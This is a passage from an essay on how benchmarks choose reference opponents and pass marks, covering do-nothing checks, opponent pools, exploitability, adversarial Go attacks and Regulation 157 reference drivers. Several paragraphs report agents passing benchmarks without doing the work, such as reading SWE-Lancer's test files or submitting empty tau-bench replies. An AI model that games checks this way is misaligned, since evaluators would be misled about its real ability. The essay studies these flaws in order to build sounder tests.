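The check works only if the differences in quality are larger than the noise. Ding and Feng decided in advance that a difference below 2 euros would not matter in practice. In their main tests, the smallest difference they could detect with 80% probability ranged from 1.30 to 3.03 euros, so the least sensitive test might miss a difference of 2.5 euros, which would matter. The optimiser's lead of 4.28 euros over the grower's setting is well above this range. GLM-5.3 Flash's lead of 0.28 euros is far below it, so the benchmark can't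 rank GLM-5.3 Flash against the grower's setting.

Ding and Feng also checked that the same actions always get the same score. They replayed 12 campaigns on another machine and reran 8 evaluations, and the results were identical to the last bit. The replays used the language models' recorded replies, so they show that the simulator and the scoring are repeatable, but a fresh run of the same model could still score differently. The grower's setting involves no language model, so its score should change only if someone alters the benchmark or the way it runs.

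A surprising ranking doesn't always mean that the benchmark is at fault. In a pilot on eight sites, Ding and Feng's first optimiser scored 7.30 euros below the grower's setting. The score could have been misleading, but a poor optimiser seems the likelier explanation, because it had only a few half-year crops to learn from and its results varied wildly between repeats on the same site. Ding and Feng replaced it and reported the change. They tuned the replacement on separate development sites, so its lead on the test sites is a real result. Still, they were looking for an optimiser that could beat the grower's setting, so this lead is weaker evidence for the benchmark than a win by their first choice would have been.

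Comparing successive generations of language models is a looser version of the check. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gave six agents 75 healthcare tasks and reports steady improvement from one generation to the next. A working benchmark should show this, but nobody established separately that the newer models were better at healthcare. People also believe newer models are better partly because of their scores on other benchmarks, which may share the same faults.

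Zhu and colleagues also suggest checking whether agents' success follows the order of task difficulty. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut.

### What a pass leaves open

An essay test that only counts words would give a blank page zero and a long prize-winning essay a high score. It would also put the average essays of 10-, 14- and 18-year-olds in the right order, because older pupils tend to write more. The test would pass all three checks, but a candidate could outscore everyone by writing twenty pages of nonsense.

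Something similar happened with SlowLab on a smaller scale. In the original run, a software error passed the settings to part of the optimiser in the wrong order. The optimiser still beat the grower's setting by 1.76 euros, so the policies came out in the expected order even though one of them wasn't working properly. After the correction, its lead grew to 4.28 euros. The error also affected what Ding and Feng could conclude about the language models. GLM trailed the optimiser by 1.43 euros in the original run, which wasn't statistically significant, and by 3.99 euros after the correction, which was.

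A more basic limitation is that the order of SlowLab's policies is established only within its simulation. Before the study, Ding and Feng compared the simulator with measurements from real greenhouses in a 2019 competition. Carbon dioxide error was within the limit they had set in advance, but the typical error was 2.58 °C for temperature and 9.98 percentage points for humidity, above their limits of 2.04 and 8.50. They therefore don't present the scores as predictions for a real greenhouse, where two policies might rank differently.

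The do-nothing check also catches only some flaws. An idle agent would presumably fail SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, because the bugs would remain in the code. But Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without solving any task, because it could access the test files. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a pass need not show the intended ability, and that flaws that once seemed harmless can become exploitable as agents improve.

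Testers can find more grading flaws by running policies that are wrong in one known way. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, the agent has to tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but reversed budget decisions, and the replies got full credit. Running a do-nothing agent would not have exposed this flaw, because that agent would have sent no totals. However, this method only shows whether the grader catches the errors that testers thought to try.

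Showing that a test measures the right thing takes many kinds of evidence, but a single failed check can still show that part of it doesn't. If an empty response passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, then a pass on those tasks does not show that an agent understood the ticket rules, however many models people have tested on τ-bench and however well its scores agree with those of other benchmarks.

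I think this reply is right about the do-nothing check, though the failure counts against only the tasks it concerns, not the other 62%. Whether the reply is right about the other two checks depends on how well the testers know their policies. Most of the reference solutions that failed in the *Permission Denied* replays belonged to tasks that were still solvable, and SlowLab's first optimiser probably ranked below the grower's setting because it was a poor optimiser. Testers don't need to verify the quality of an empty reply, and running one takes almost no effort. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found no trivial agent's score in the published documentation of SWE-Lancer, the database benchmark BIRD or the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

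## The case for a pool of opponents or a search for the worst one

Suppose the reference in a rock-paper-scissors test always plays rock. A candidate that always plays paper wins every game against it but loses every game to an opponent that always plays scissors. People who think one fixed opponent is not enough have cases like this in mind.

Testers commonly remedy this by using a *reference pool*, which is a fixed set of reference policies, or by searching, for each candidate, for the opponent that does best against it.

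A pool of opponents is less useful if testers look only at the average score, which can hide a weakness. Suppose the pool has three members, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and a tie counts as half a win. A candidate that always plays paper beats one, ties with one and loses to one, so it averages 50%. A candidate that picks each move at random with equal probability also averages 50%, although nobody can beat it in the long run and the first candidate is trivial to beat. Their lowest scores against any single member differ, at 0% for the first candidate and 50% for the second.

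The average also depends on who is in the pool. If eight of ten members always play rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, the candidate that always plays paper scores 85%.

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built the test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* around pools because they worried that agents that train together would learn each other's habits and do well as a group but badly with anyone else.

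Their test has four steps:

1. The testers publish a *substrate*, meaning the map, the objects and the rules of a game. Developers can train on it for as long as they like.
2. The developer's training method produces a group of agents, the *focal population*.
3. The testers fill some of the places in the game with focal agents and the rest with a *background population*, which consists of frozen bots that the focal agents have never met. A substrate combined with a background population is a *scenario*.
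4. The focal agents play without any further training. The score is their average reward, and the bots' rewards don't count.

A scenario is in *resident mode* if focal agents outnumber the bots, and in *visitor mode* if the bots outnumber the focal agents. Resident mode tests whether the group's way of doing things persists when a few strangers join. Leibo and colleagues compare the two modes to the situation facing a maker of self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars need to cope with both.

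Writing the bots by hand would take a lot of work, so Leibo and colleagues used custom rewards to train most of the bots' behaviour. In a game called Clean Up, players eat berries that stop growing when a river gets too dirty, and each player would rather eat than clean. One bot cleans only while other players are cleaning. For a version of rock-paper-scissors where players first gather the items they will play, the researchers trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors, along with bots that were free to choose. Before using a bot, they watched it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaved as intended.

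They then tried three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Each agent trained for a billion steps. Each algorithm also had a "prosocial" variant, which trained on the group's average reward instead of the agent's own.

Some agents did well in training but badly with strangers. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too, the prosocial variants of two algorithms scored about as well as the ordinary ones in training, but closer to random play in the test scenarios. The prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so they had never learned to deal with players who took advantage of them. Testing the agents only with their training partners would have missed this weakness.

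In Clean Up, however, the prosocial agents were the only ones that did significantly better than random. An average over scenarios therefore depends on how many of each kind the pool contains, and Leibo and colleagues say this about their own ranking of the three algorithms.

They also had trouble finding the best possible score for each scenario. They trained an "exploiter" directly against the bots, expecting it to reach that score. In some competitive games the bots were so strong that the exploiter never learned to beat them, and agents that had trained against each other did better. In Clean Up, the exploiters failed because they were selfish in a game that needs cooperation. Training directly against a fixed opponent doesn't always find the best reply to it, which also matters for the second remedy.

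*Melting Pot 2.0* expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also lets players in the same game have different roles, with different actions and observations.

### MG-Ref, a pool of agents from 2025

Melting Pot's bots are there to behave in particular ways. Another approach is to freeze the best entries from a competition. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents. The agents played four games:

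- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields;
- a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players talk before they choose whether to cooperate;
- Codenames, in which one player gives one-word clues to a teammate;
- Secret Mafia, in which six players try to work out who among them is secretly working against the rest.

The organisers released MG-Ref, a pool of frozen entries, so that people can test later agents offline. They chose the entries from the top of the division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Three teams' agents serve as references in the first three games, and four agents serve in Secret Mafia.

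They also wanted references that seldom make illegal moves. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent of that division made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. An agent could rise in the ranking by staying in the game while others forfeited. The four Secret Mafia references forfeited between 0% and 9% of their games, compared with 33% for a lower-ranked entry. The problem remains in Codenames, where one reference ended a quarter of its games with an illegal clue.

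A new agent plays 198 games. The schedule gives it every seat or role and every reference equally often:

| Game | References | Games | How the number arises | 95% margin on a win rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 3 | 30 | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | ±18 points |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 36 | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 orders × 2 repeats | ±16 points |
| Codenames | 3 | 36 | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | ±16 points |
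| Secret Mafia | 4 | 96 | 4 choices of which reference appears twice × 6 seats × 4 repeats | ±10 points |

The agent also gets a skill rating for each game from TrueSkill, which tracks each player's skill as an estimate with an uncertainty and updates both after every match. The references keep their ratings from the competition, so only the new agent's rating changes. Two labs that test agents a year apart therefore rate them on the same scale, as long as both run the references the same way.

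Later agents' results against this pool have wide margins of error. An agent that won 20 of its 30 Colonel Blotto games would have a 95% confidence interval for its win rate of about 49% to 81%, so even that result wouldn't show that it was better than the pool. The organisers let users increase the number of games to narrow the margins.

Playing more games doesn't improve the choice of references. The organisers picked the three agents by their overall standing across three games, and some are weak in one of those games. RLGaming's agent won only 1.9% of its 257 prisoner's dilemma games in the final stage, and STARS's won 17.8%. Corleone's agent won 47.5% and had the second-highest rating in that game and division, but it isn't in the pool. A high score in MG-Ref's prisoner's dilemma is therefore less impressive than "beat the top three of 2025" suggests.

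The references are small, but they can still be strong opponents. In2AI's entry, which has 8 billion parameters, also came first overall in the division without a size limit, ahead of an entry that prompted GPT-5. But if later agents win nearly every game against all three references, the pool can't rank them, just as AlpacaEval's first anchor could no longer separate the best chatbots.

Secret Mafia results need the most caution. The organisers found that stable ratings would probably require more than 15 active agents, but each MG-Ref game has only five different ones, including the newcomer. They call the resulting rating a local estimate and want users to look at the error counts first. In all four games, the safest conclusion from a good result is that the agent does well with these few agents. Whether it would do well with the agents of 2027 depends on how closely they resemble the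 pool.

### Exploitability

The second remedy does not use a list of opponents. It applies most naturally to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Let v(π, σ) be the candidate's average payoff when it plays policy π and its opponent plays σ. A *best response* to π, written b(π), is an opponent's policy that makes this payoff as low as possible. Let v\* be the value of the game, which is the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee against anyone. Then

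exploitability(π) = v\* − v(π, b(π))

A candidate's exploitability is how much worse it does than a perfect player when each faces the opponent it does worst against. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Approximate Exploitability* and average over the two seats, since moving first may be an advantage.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetric, so its value v\* is 0. If the candidate always plays paper, the best response is scissors. The candidate's payoff is then −1, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the maximum for this game.

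We can find a mixed policy's exploitability by working out what each pure reply would earn against it. Suppose a player chooses scissors 70% of the time and paper 30%. An opponent that always plays rock earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per game. One that always plays scissors earns 0.3, and one that always plays paper loses 0.7. Rock is the best response, so the exploitability is 0.4.

| Policy | Best response | Exploitability |
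|---|---|---|
| Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 70% scissors, 30% paper | Rock | 0.4 |
| 40% paper, 30% rock, 30% scissors | Scissors | 0.1 |
| Equal thirds | Any | 0 |

The search can skip opponents that mix their moves, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its pure moves earn and so can't do better than the best of them. Exploitability therefore supports a claim about every possible opponent, which neither a single reference nor a pool can do.

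### Exact and learned best responses

In a longer game, the calculation relies on the candidate being frozen. A candidate with a fixed policy is part of the environment, so finding the best response becomes a one-player problem. A program can work backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, it picks the move with the highest average payoff, given how the candidate will reply. If the candidate has hidden cards, the program weights each possible hand by how likely the candidate would be to play this way with that hand.

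This gives the exact answer, but the program has to go through the whole game. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em at roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, which makes an exact calculation barely feasible. The no-limit version has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, which is too many.

In large games, testers instead train an opponent against the frozen candidate by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its reward. Timbers and colleagues propose a version that also searches ahead before each move. During the search, it can use the candidate's policy to estimate which hidden cards the candidate holds.

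A learned best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability. By definition, no opponent can push the candidate's payoff below v(π, b(π)). If a trained opponent σ pushes it down to v(π, σ), then

v\* − v(π, σ) ≤ exploitability(π)

A successful attack therefore proves that the candidate is at least that exploitable, apart from sampling error in the win rate, but a failed attack proves very little. For example, if a search against the always-paper player tried only rock and paper, its best result would be a tie, and it would report a bound of zero for a player that is as exploitable as possible.

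Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, they trained an agent by a standard method and then trained a neural network to exploit it. The network found 93% of the agent's true exploitability, and 86% for a player that moved at random.

The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than the random player, though matches against a strong opponent had made it look much less so. A near-perfect policy beat the agent by 0.72 points per game, while a best response would win by about 2.39, more than three times as much. The near-perfect policy won by less because it plays safely against every opponent rather than targeting one opponent's weaknesses.

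The bound can also be loose for reasons that have little to do with the candidate. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned opponent with an older method that relies on a hand-written rule about poker. Against a player that always calls, the learned opponent found only 69% of the exploitability and the older method found 99%. Against a random player, the figures were 99% and 65%. Testers with the resources should run several kinds of search and report the worst result for the candidate.

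### Average, worst in the pool, worst found

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested the same agents with both a pool of opponents and a search for the worst one. The agents play the official two-against-two tournament format of Pokémon, in which each player brings a team of six, and the researchers estimate that about 10¹³⁹ teams are possible. They trained agents on 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams and had the agents in each group play each other and some simpler programs.

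The highest-rated agent in the one-team group had learned first from human games and then from playing its own past versions. It won 76% of its games on average against the ten other players, but lost 83 of 100 to one of them. That opponent lost 62–38 to a third agent, which the top-rated agent had beaten 83–17, so the three formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

Angliss and colleagues then trained an exploiter against the best agent of each group. Each exploiter started from the policy that imitated humans, because one that starts with random moves may never beat a strong agent and so would have no wins to learn from. After 3 million training steps, the exploiters won about 100% of their games against each of the four agents. The one-team agent therefore had an average win rate of 76%, a lowest win rate of 17% against any member of the pool, and a win rate of about zero against the opponent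 found by search.

They report the exploiter's win rate itself as "exploitability", so a perfect player in a balanced game would score 50%, not zero. For agents that can play several teams, they report the worst match-up, so an agent that scores 100% may still win with some teams.

The same one-team agent won all five of its matches against an intermediate human player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But after enough games, strong human players adapted and beat it. This suggests that the weaknesses the exploiter found matter outside the training set-up, although nobody has shown that the humans used the same ones.

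### KataGo

The best-known search for a worst opponent targeted KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe the attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. While planning its moves, the second program could use the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies.

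The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go so poorly that human amateurs could easily beat it. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a loop of stones and then slowly surround the loop. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

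A pool of strong Go programs would probably not have revealed this. Those programs came from similar training, shared some of the weakness, and were not trained to steer the game towards such positions. The most informative opponent was a weak player that nobody would have chosen based on its rating.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They looked at three defences and trained new attackers against each:

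- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the loop positions to its training, and a new attacker won 91% of its games against that version.
- Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders produced a version that lost 81% of its games to the next attacker.
- A Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78%.

Some of the defended programs could handle the old attacks, so they would have passed if testers had only added a frozen copy of the original attacker to a pool. Testing a defence requires training a new attacker against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the loop, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples but still made the underlying misjudgement.

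### Freezing one champion after another

A benchmark can combine the two remedies by adding each newly found opponent to the test. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, do something close to this in a system where language models write and revise game-playing programs. They argue that programs tend to overfit to the quirks of a static opponent. When the programs stop improving against the current opponent, the best one enters a separate tournament, and if it does well enough, it is frozen and becomes the next opponent. Programs are ranked only against others that faced the same opponent, so the system loses the simple comparison over time that makes a single frozen reference attractive.

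Each new opponent is expected to push the programs towards more robust play. This may well happen, but it isn't guaranteed if only the latest champion stays in the test. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the first champion is rock, the next is paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each one beats its predecessor, but the third replacement is no better than the original.

Keeping the old champions in the pool prevents this loop, since a return to rock would now lose to paper. Angliss and colleagues' one-team agent trained this way, against randomly chosen past versions of itself, and the exploiter still beat it nearly every time. The past versions all came from the same training, so they may have been too similar to expose its weaknesses.

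### Objections to worst-case scores

Timbers and colleagues themselves raise an objection to exploitability. A strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the maximum exploitability, and so does a program that resigns on its first move, because the best response beats each of them every time. Yet almost anyone would say that the first is the better player.

In *VGC-Bench*, the exploiter beat all four of the best agents about 100% of the time, so the measure can't separate them. But in direct matches with the team they had both trained on, the one-team agent beat the 30-team agent 92–8. With teams that neither had seen before, the 30-team agent won 67–33. A buyer would want to know about such large differences in ability.

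Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how hard the candidate is to exploit, for instance by how much training the opponent needs. The program that resigns loses to any opponent, while a rare flaw might take months to find. This is sensible, but the result depends on the attacker's methods. The player that always calls looked fairly hard to exploit until somebody attacked it with a rule that happened to suit it. The amount of training also matters less once an attack is public, as happened in Go, where people could copy the attack.

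Another objection is that candidates may never meet their worst opponent. If every opponent a rock-paper-scissors player meets always plays rock, the best policy is to always play paper, even though its exploitability is 1. The perfect player, with an exploitability of 0, would win only a third of its games and lose another third. In Caen and colleagues' poker experiment, too, the agent that departed from near-perfect play won far more from a reckless opponent. A low exploitability therefore certifies only that nobody can take much advantage of the candidate, not how well the candidate takes advantage of others.

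This objection matters more when people have a reason to search. A spam filter or a poker program that plays for money will face people who look for its weaknesses and keep using any they find. A program that plays casual games with beginners mostly won't, so an average over typical opponents is closer to what its users will experience.

Finding best responses also takes a lot of compute. An anchor's stored answers take the same compute to produce whether there are two candidates or two hundred, and a pool like MG-Ref needs 198 games for each new agent. A search needs a new training run for every candidate, because an opponent that exploits one may be useless against the next. For an agent that plays 30 teams, Angliss and colleagues' definition requires a separate exploiter for each team. A fair comparison also needs the same search method and budget for every candidate, because if testers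 search harder against one, it will look worse just because of the extra search.

Finally, the worst case is much less useful when the other player is a partner. In Codenames, the worst possible teammate gives misleading clues on purpose, and every candidate would do badly with that teammate. A varied pool of partners who are trying to help makes more sense for testing cooperation, and many of Melting Pot's scenarios use one. Searches for the worst opponent are most useful in contests and security tests, where the other side wants the candidate to fail.

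### Perfect play as the reference

If imperfect opponents have quirks, testers might prefer a perfect one. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means an *equilibrium* policy, which guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent and so has an exploitability of zero. Rock-paper-scissors has only one such policy, which plays each move at random a third of the time, but many games have several, and these can differ in the moves they play.

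A well-known case is Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the first player can then check or bet one more chip. In one equilibrium, the first player always checks, even with the king. In another, the first player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. Both are perfect in the sense that neither loses more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against the best possible opponent.

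Suppose testers score a candidate by how far its choices are from the reference's. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. It is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same move. If the reference always bets with the king and the candidate always checks, the distance at that decision is 1, the worst possible score, even though the candidate may be following the other equilibrium perfectly.

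Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) face this problem in *Instrumenting Failure*, a study of three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five small games with hidden information, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. At each decision, Kingston and colleagues recorded the model's move and separately asked it what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves. They computed their reference with CFR+, an algorithm that plays against itself, shifts probability towards moves that would have done better, and averages its policy over time. The resulting policy is nearly perfect, with an exploitability of at most 0.013% of the largest payoff in each game.

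They score the models on eight properties, and five of these depend on which equilibrium the reference happens to be:

- whether the model mixes its moves well;
- how well calibrated its stated beliefs are;
- whether it plays sensibly in positions that the reference almost never reaches;
- whether its beliefs are accurate and its moves fit them;
- how well it uses chances to gain information.

The other three compare the model with itself, so they need no reference. They test whether it plays the same way when the options are relabeled, whether it responds the same way when all payoffs are rescaled, and whether it improves over repeated hands.

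The stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 away from the correct ones in total variation distance. But "correct" here assumes that the opponent plays the CFR+ policy, and the models also faced other opponents. One of these always bets, so its bets carry no information about its card, unlike bets from the CFR+ policy. A model that worked this out and ignored the bet would be right about its actual opponent but would be marked wrong. Similarly, a model that made unusual moves to exploit the constant betting would move away from the reference and win more.

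Kingston and colleagues therefore interpret these distances as departures from one reference, not as lost value. They chose CFR+ because it is precise and takes little compute to check in small games, and they don't claim it defines optimal play.

Exploitability avoids the problem of multiple equilibria in two-player zero-sum games because it compares payoffs, not moves. All equilibria of such a game have the same value v\*, so the two Kuhn poker policies both have zero exploitability. In other games, different equilibria can have different payoffs. In a stag hunt, for example, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate or for both to refuse, since neither can gain by changing course alone, but both do much better when they cooperate. A tester who wants to use an equilibrium as the reference in such a game first has to decide which one the candidate should be playing.

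## The case for a reference that defines acceptable performance

A regulator who approves a car has to decide whether it is safe enough, which neither a ranking nor a measure of exploitability can establish. Comparing the car's accident rate with that of human drivers takes a lot of driving, because fatal accidents are so rare. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on German accident statistics, that a maker would need 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving to show at the 5% significance level that its automated car is about twice as good as human-driven cars.

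Regulators have tried using a frozen reference. In Regulation 157, a simulated driver's results in dangerous situations set the pass mark for automated cars.

### How Regulation 157 sorts collisions

The UN Economic Commission for Europe, or UNECE, hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle rules. In the amended text of Regulation 157 that UNECE published, some paragraphs state directly which collisions an automated lane keeping system must avoid. One of them covers the *cut-in*, in which a slower car from the next lane moves in front of the automated car. The system must avoid the collision if

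TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is how much faster the automated car is going, in metres per second. TTC is the *time to collision*, the gap between the cars divided by v. Regulators measure it when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The formula describes a driver who reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². Losing a speed difference of v at that rate uses up v²/12 metres of the gap, or v/12 seconds of TTC. The rule applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

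For conditions that these paragraphs don't cover, the standard is a competent and careful human driver. An annex offers two simulated drivers as guidance on what that means in three situations: cut-ins; *cut-outs*, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one; and sudden braking by the car ahead. A collision counts as *unpreventable* if the simulated driver couldn't avoid it. The annex notes that an automated car may well avoid some of these collisions, but doesn't require it to.

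### The reaction-time model

The older of the two simulated drivers reacts with fixed timings. Cars normally wander a little within their lane, so the driver ignores the other car until its centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach their full deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

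The driver brakes for a cut-in only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. For a braking car ahead, the 0.4 seconds start when that car's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². The driver can't steer out of the way in any of the three situations.

### The fuzzy safety model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed the other simulated driver, which looks ahead and brakes in proportion to the danger. "Fuzzy" means that the danger can take any value from 0 to 1.

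In a cut-in, the model first checks whether the two cars could touch. Let d_lat and d_lon be the sideways and lengthwise distances between them, u_lat the other car's sideways speed, and u_ego and u_other the two forward speeds. There is a possible conflict if the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the automated car's lane, and

d_lat / u_lat < (d_lon + length of both cars) / (u_ego − u_other) + 0.1 s

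The left side is how long the other car needs to move across. The right side is how long the automated car needs to get completely past it, plus a tenth of a second.

The model then calculates two measures of danger. The *proactive* measure, PFS, asks what would happen if the other car braked as hard as it could. It uses two distances:

- d_safe = u_ego τ + u_ego² / (2 b_comf) − u_other² / (2 b_other) + d₁
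- d_unsafe = u_ego τ + u_ego² / (2 b_max) − u_other² / (2 b_other)

The reaction time τ is 0.75 seconds. Comfortable braking b_comf is 4 m/s², the automated car's hardest braking b_max is 6, and the other car's hardest braking b_other is 7. The gap that should remain once both cars have stopped, d₁, is 2 metres. PFS is 0 if d_lon − d₁ is above d_safe and 1 if it is below d_unsafe. In between, it rises in a straight line as the gap shrinks:

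PFS = (d_lon − d₁ − d_safe) / (d_unsafe − d_safe)

The *critical* measure, CFS, assumes that the other car keeps its speed, so any danger it finds is more immediate. Let a′ be the automated car's current acceleration, or −4 m/s² if it is already braking harder than that. After the reaction time its speed will be u_next = u_ego + a′τ, and the gap will have shrunk by

d_new = ((u_ego + u_next) / 2 − u_other) τ

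If the automated car will still be the faster one, the two distances are

- D_safe = d_new + (u_next − u_other)² / (2 b_comf)
- D_unsafe = d_new + (u_next − u_other)² / (2 b_max)

If it won't be, D_safe and D_unsafe both equal the amount the gap shrinks while it slows to the other car's speed at its current deceleration. CFS is 0 at or above D_safe, 1 below D_unsafe, and (d_lon − D_safe) / (D_unsafe − D_safe) in between.

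Finally, the model chooses how hard to brake, in m/s²:

- 4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS is above 0;
- 4 × PFS, if CFS is 0.

The braking starts 0.75 seconds later and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in the reaction-time model.

### One cut-in worked by hand

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the other car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The other car moves sideways at 0.9 m/s. When its centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the gap is 20 metres. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide.

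The formula in the main text doesn't cover this case, so it has to be decided using the simulated drivers. The other car's tyre has 0.775 metres to go before it is 0.3 metres past the marking, which takes 0.86 seconds. By then the gap is 11.4 metres and the time to collision is 1.14 seconds, just below the required 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds.

The reaction-time driver needs about 9.5 metres to brake. While the brakes build up for 0.6 seconds, the speed difference falls by ½ × 12.65 × 0.6² = 2.28 m/s, and the gap shrinks by 6 − 12.65 × 0.6³ / 6 = 5.54 metres. Losing the remaining 7.72 m/s at full braking takes another 7.72² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.93 metres.

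The reaction takes 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds, during which the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 8.5. The cars still collide, with a speed difference of about 14 km/h, so the collision is unpreventable.

If the driver has the same brakes but reacts in 0.75 seconds, the gap is 12.5 metres when braking starts and still 3 metres when the car stops closing in, so the collision is preventable. The verdict changes at a reaction time of about 1.05 seconds, only a tenth of a second below the value in the regulation.

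The fuzzy safety model also avoids this collision. It detects the conflict from the other car's sideways speed as soon as the movement starts, when the gap is 24.2 metres, rather than after the car has moved 0.375 metres. PFS is 1, so the model requires braking of at least 4 m/s², which starts with 16.7 metres left. Even at 4 m/s², the braking needs only 14.1 metres.

| Simulated driver | Gap when braking starts | Gap needed | Verdict |
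|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-time model, 1.15 s | 8.5 m | 9.5 m | Unpreventable |
| The same with 0.75 s | 12.5 m | 9.5 m | Preventable |
| Fuzzy safety model | 16.7 m | at most 14.1 m | Preventable |

The annex offers both simulated drivers as guidance and doesn't rank them. An assessor who uses the reaction-time model would excuse a car that failed to avoid this collision, while one who uses the fuzzy safety model would not.

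If the other car had moved sideways at 1 m/s instead of 0.9, the time to collision at the marking would have been 1.23 seconds. The formula in the main text would then have required the automated car to avoid the collision, even though the reaction-time driver would still have crashed.

### How much the test set-up matters

This cut-in is a made-up example, but *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* compares reference drivers on real traffic, recorded in drone videos of German motorways. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so the researchers ran each scenario ten times, shortening the initial distance to the car in front from 2 seconds of driving to 0.2.

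They tried both drivers from the annex and a driver based on the formula in the main text. They also tried Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a published set of rules for safe distances. These are the numbers of simulations that ended in a collision:

| Scenario | Simulations | Formula driver | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 3,620 | 349 | 538 | 387 | 266 |
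| Cut-out | 8,190 | 195 | 65 | 23 | 21 |
| Braking car ahead | 4,820 | 2,202 | 1,303 | 15 | 6 |

When the car ahead brakes, the reaction-time model crashes in 27% of the simulations and the fuzzy safety model in 0.3%. An automated car could therefore meet one standard while crashing far more often than the other allows. The paper describes the reaction-time model with a delay of 0.6 seconds, not the regulation's 0.4 plus 0.75 seconds, so the exact counts may not carry over to the official version. The large gap arises instead because the reaction-time model, like the formula driver, ignores the other car's deceleration and so starts braking too late.

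Which of the two models does worse also depends on the criterion for failure. If a cut-in counts as a failure when the time to collision drops below 1 second, the formula driver fails 2,249 times and the reaction-time model 457 times. The reaction-time model did worse when only collisions counted, because the formula driver waits until the last moment, which often avoids a collision but leaves very little room.

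The researchers also varied how they simplified the recorded scenarios. To test many variations of a cut-in, an assessor must describe it with a few numbers, such as two forward speeds and one sideways speed. The regulation's version assumes the car cutting in keeps a constant forward speed. When the researchers added that car's average acceleration, the simplified cut-ins gave results closer to the recorded ones. When they assumed the car changed lanes instantly, the simulated drivers had less time to react and often failed scenarios they had passed as recorded.

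When the car ahead braked, the regulation's simplification erred in the more dangerous direction, turning many scenarios that failed in full replay into passes. The researchers recommend that future amendments require a justification for how assessors simplify scenarios. Freezing the reference driver doesn't keep the standard the same if manufacturers can describe the traffic in different ways.

### Comparing the models with real drivers

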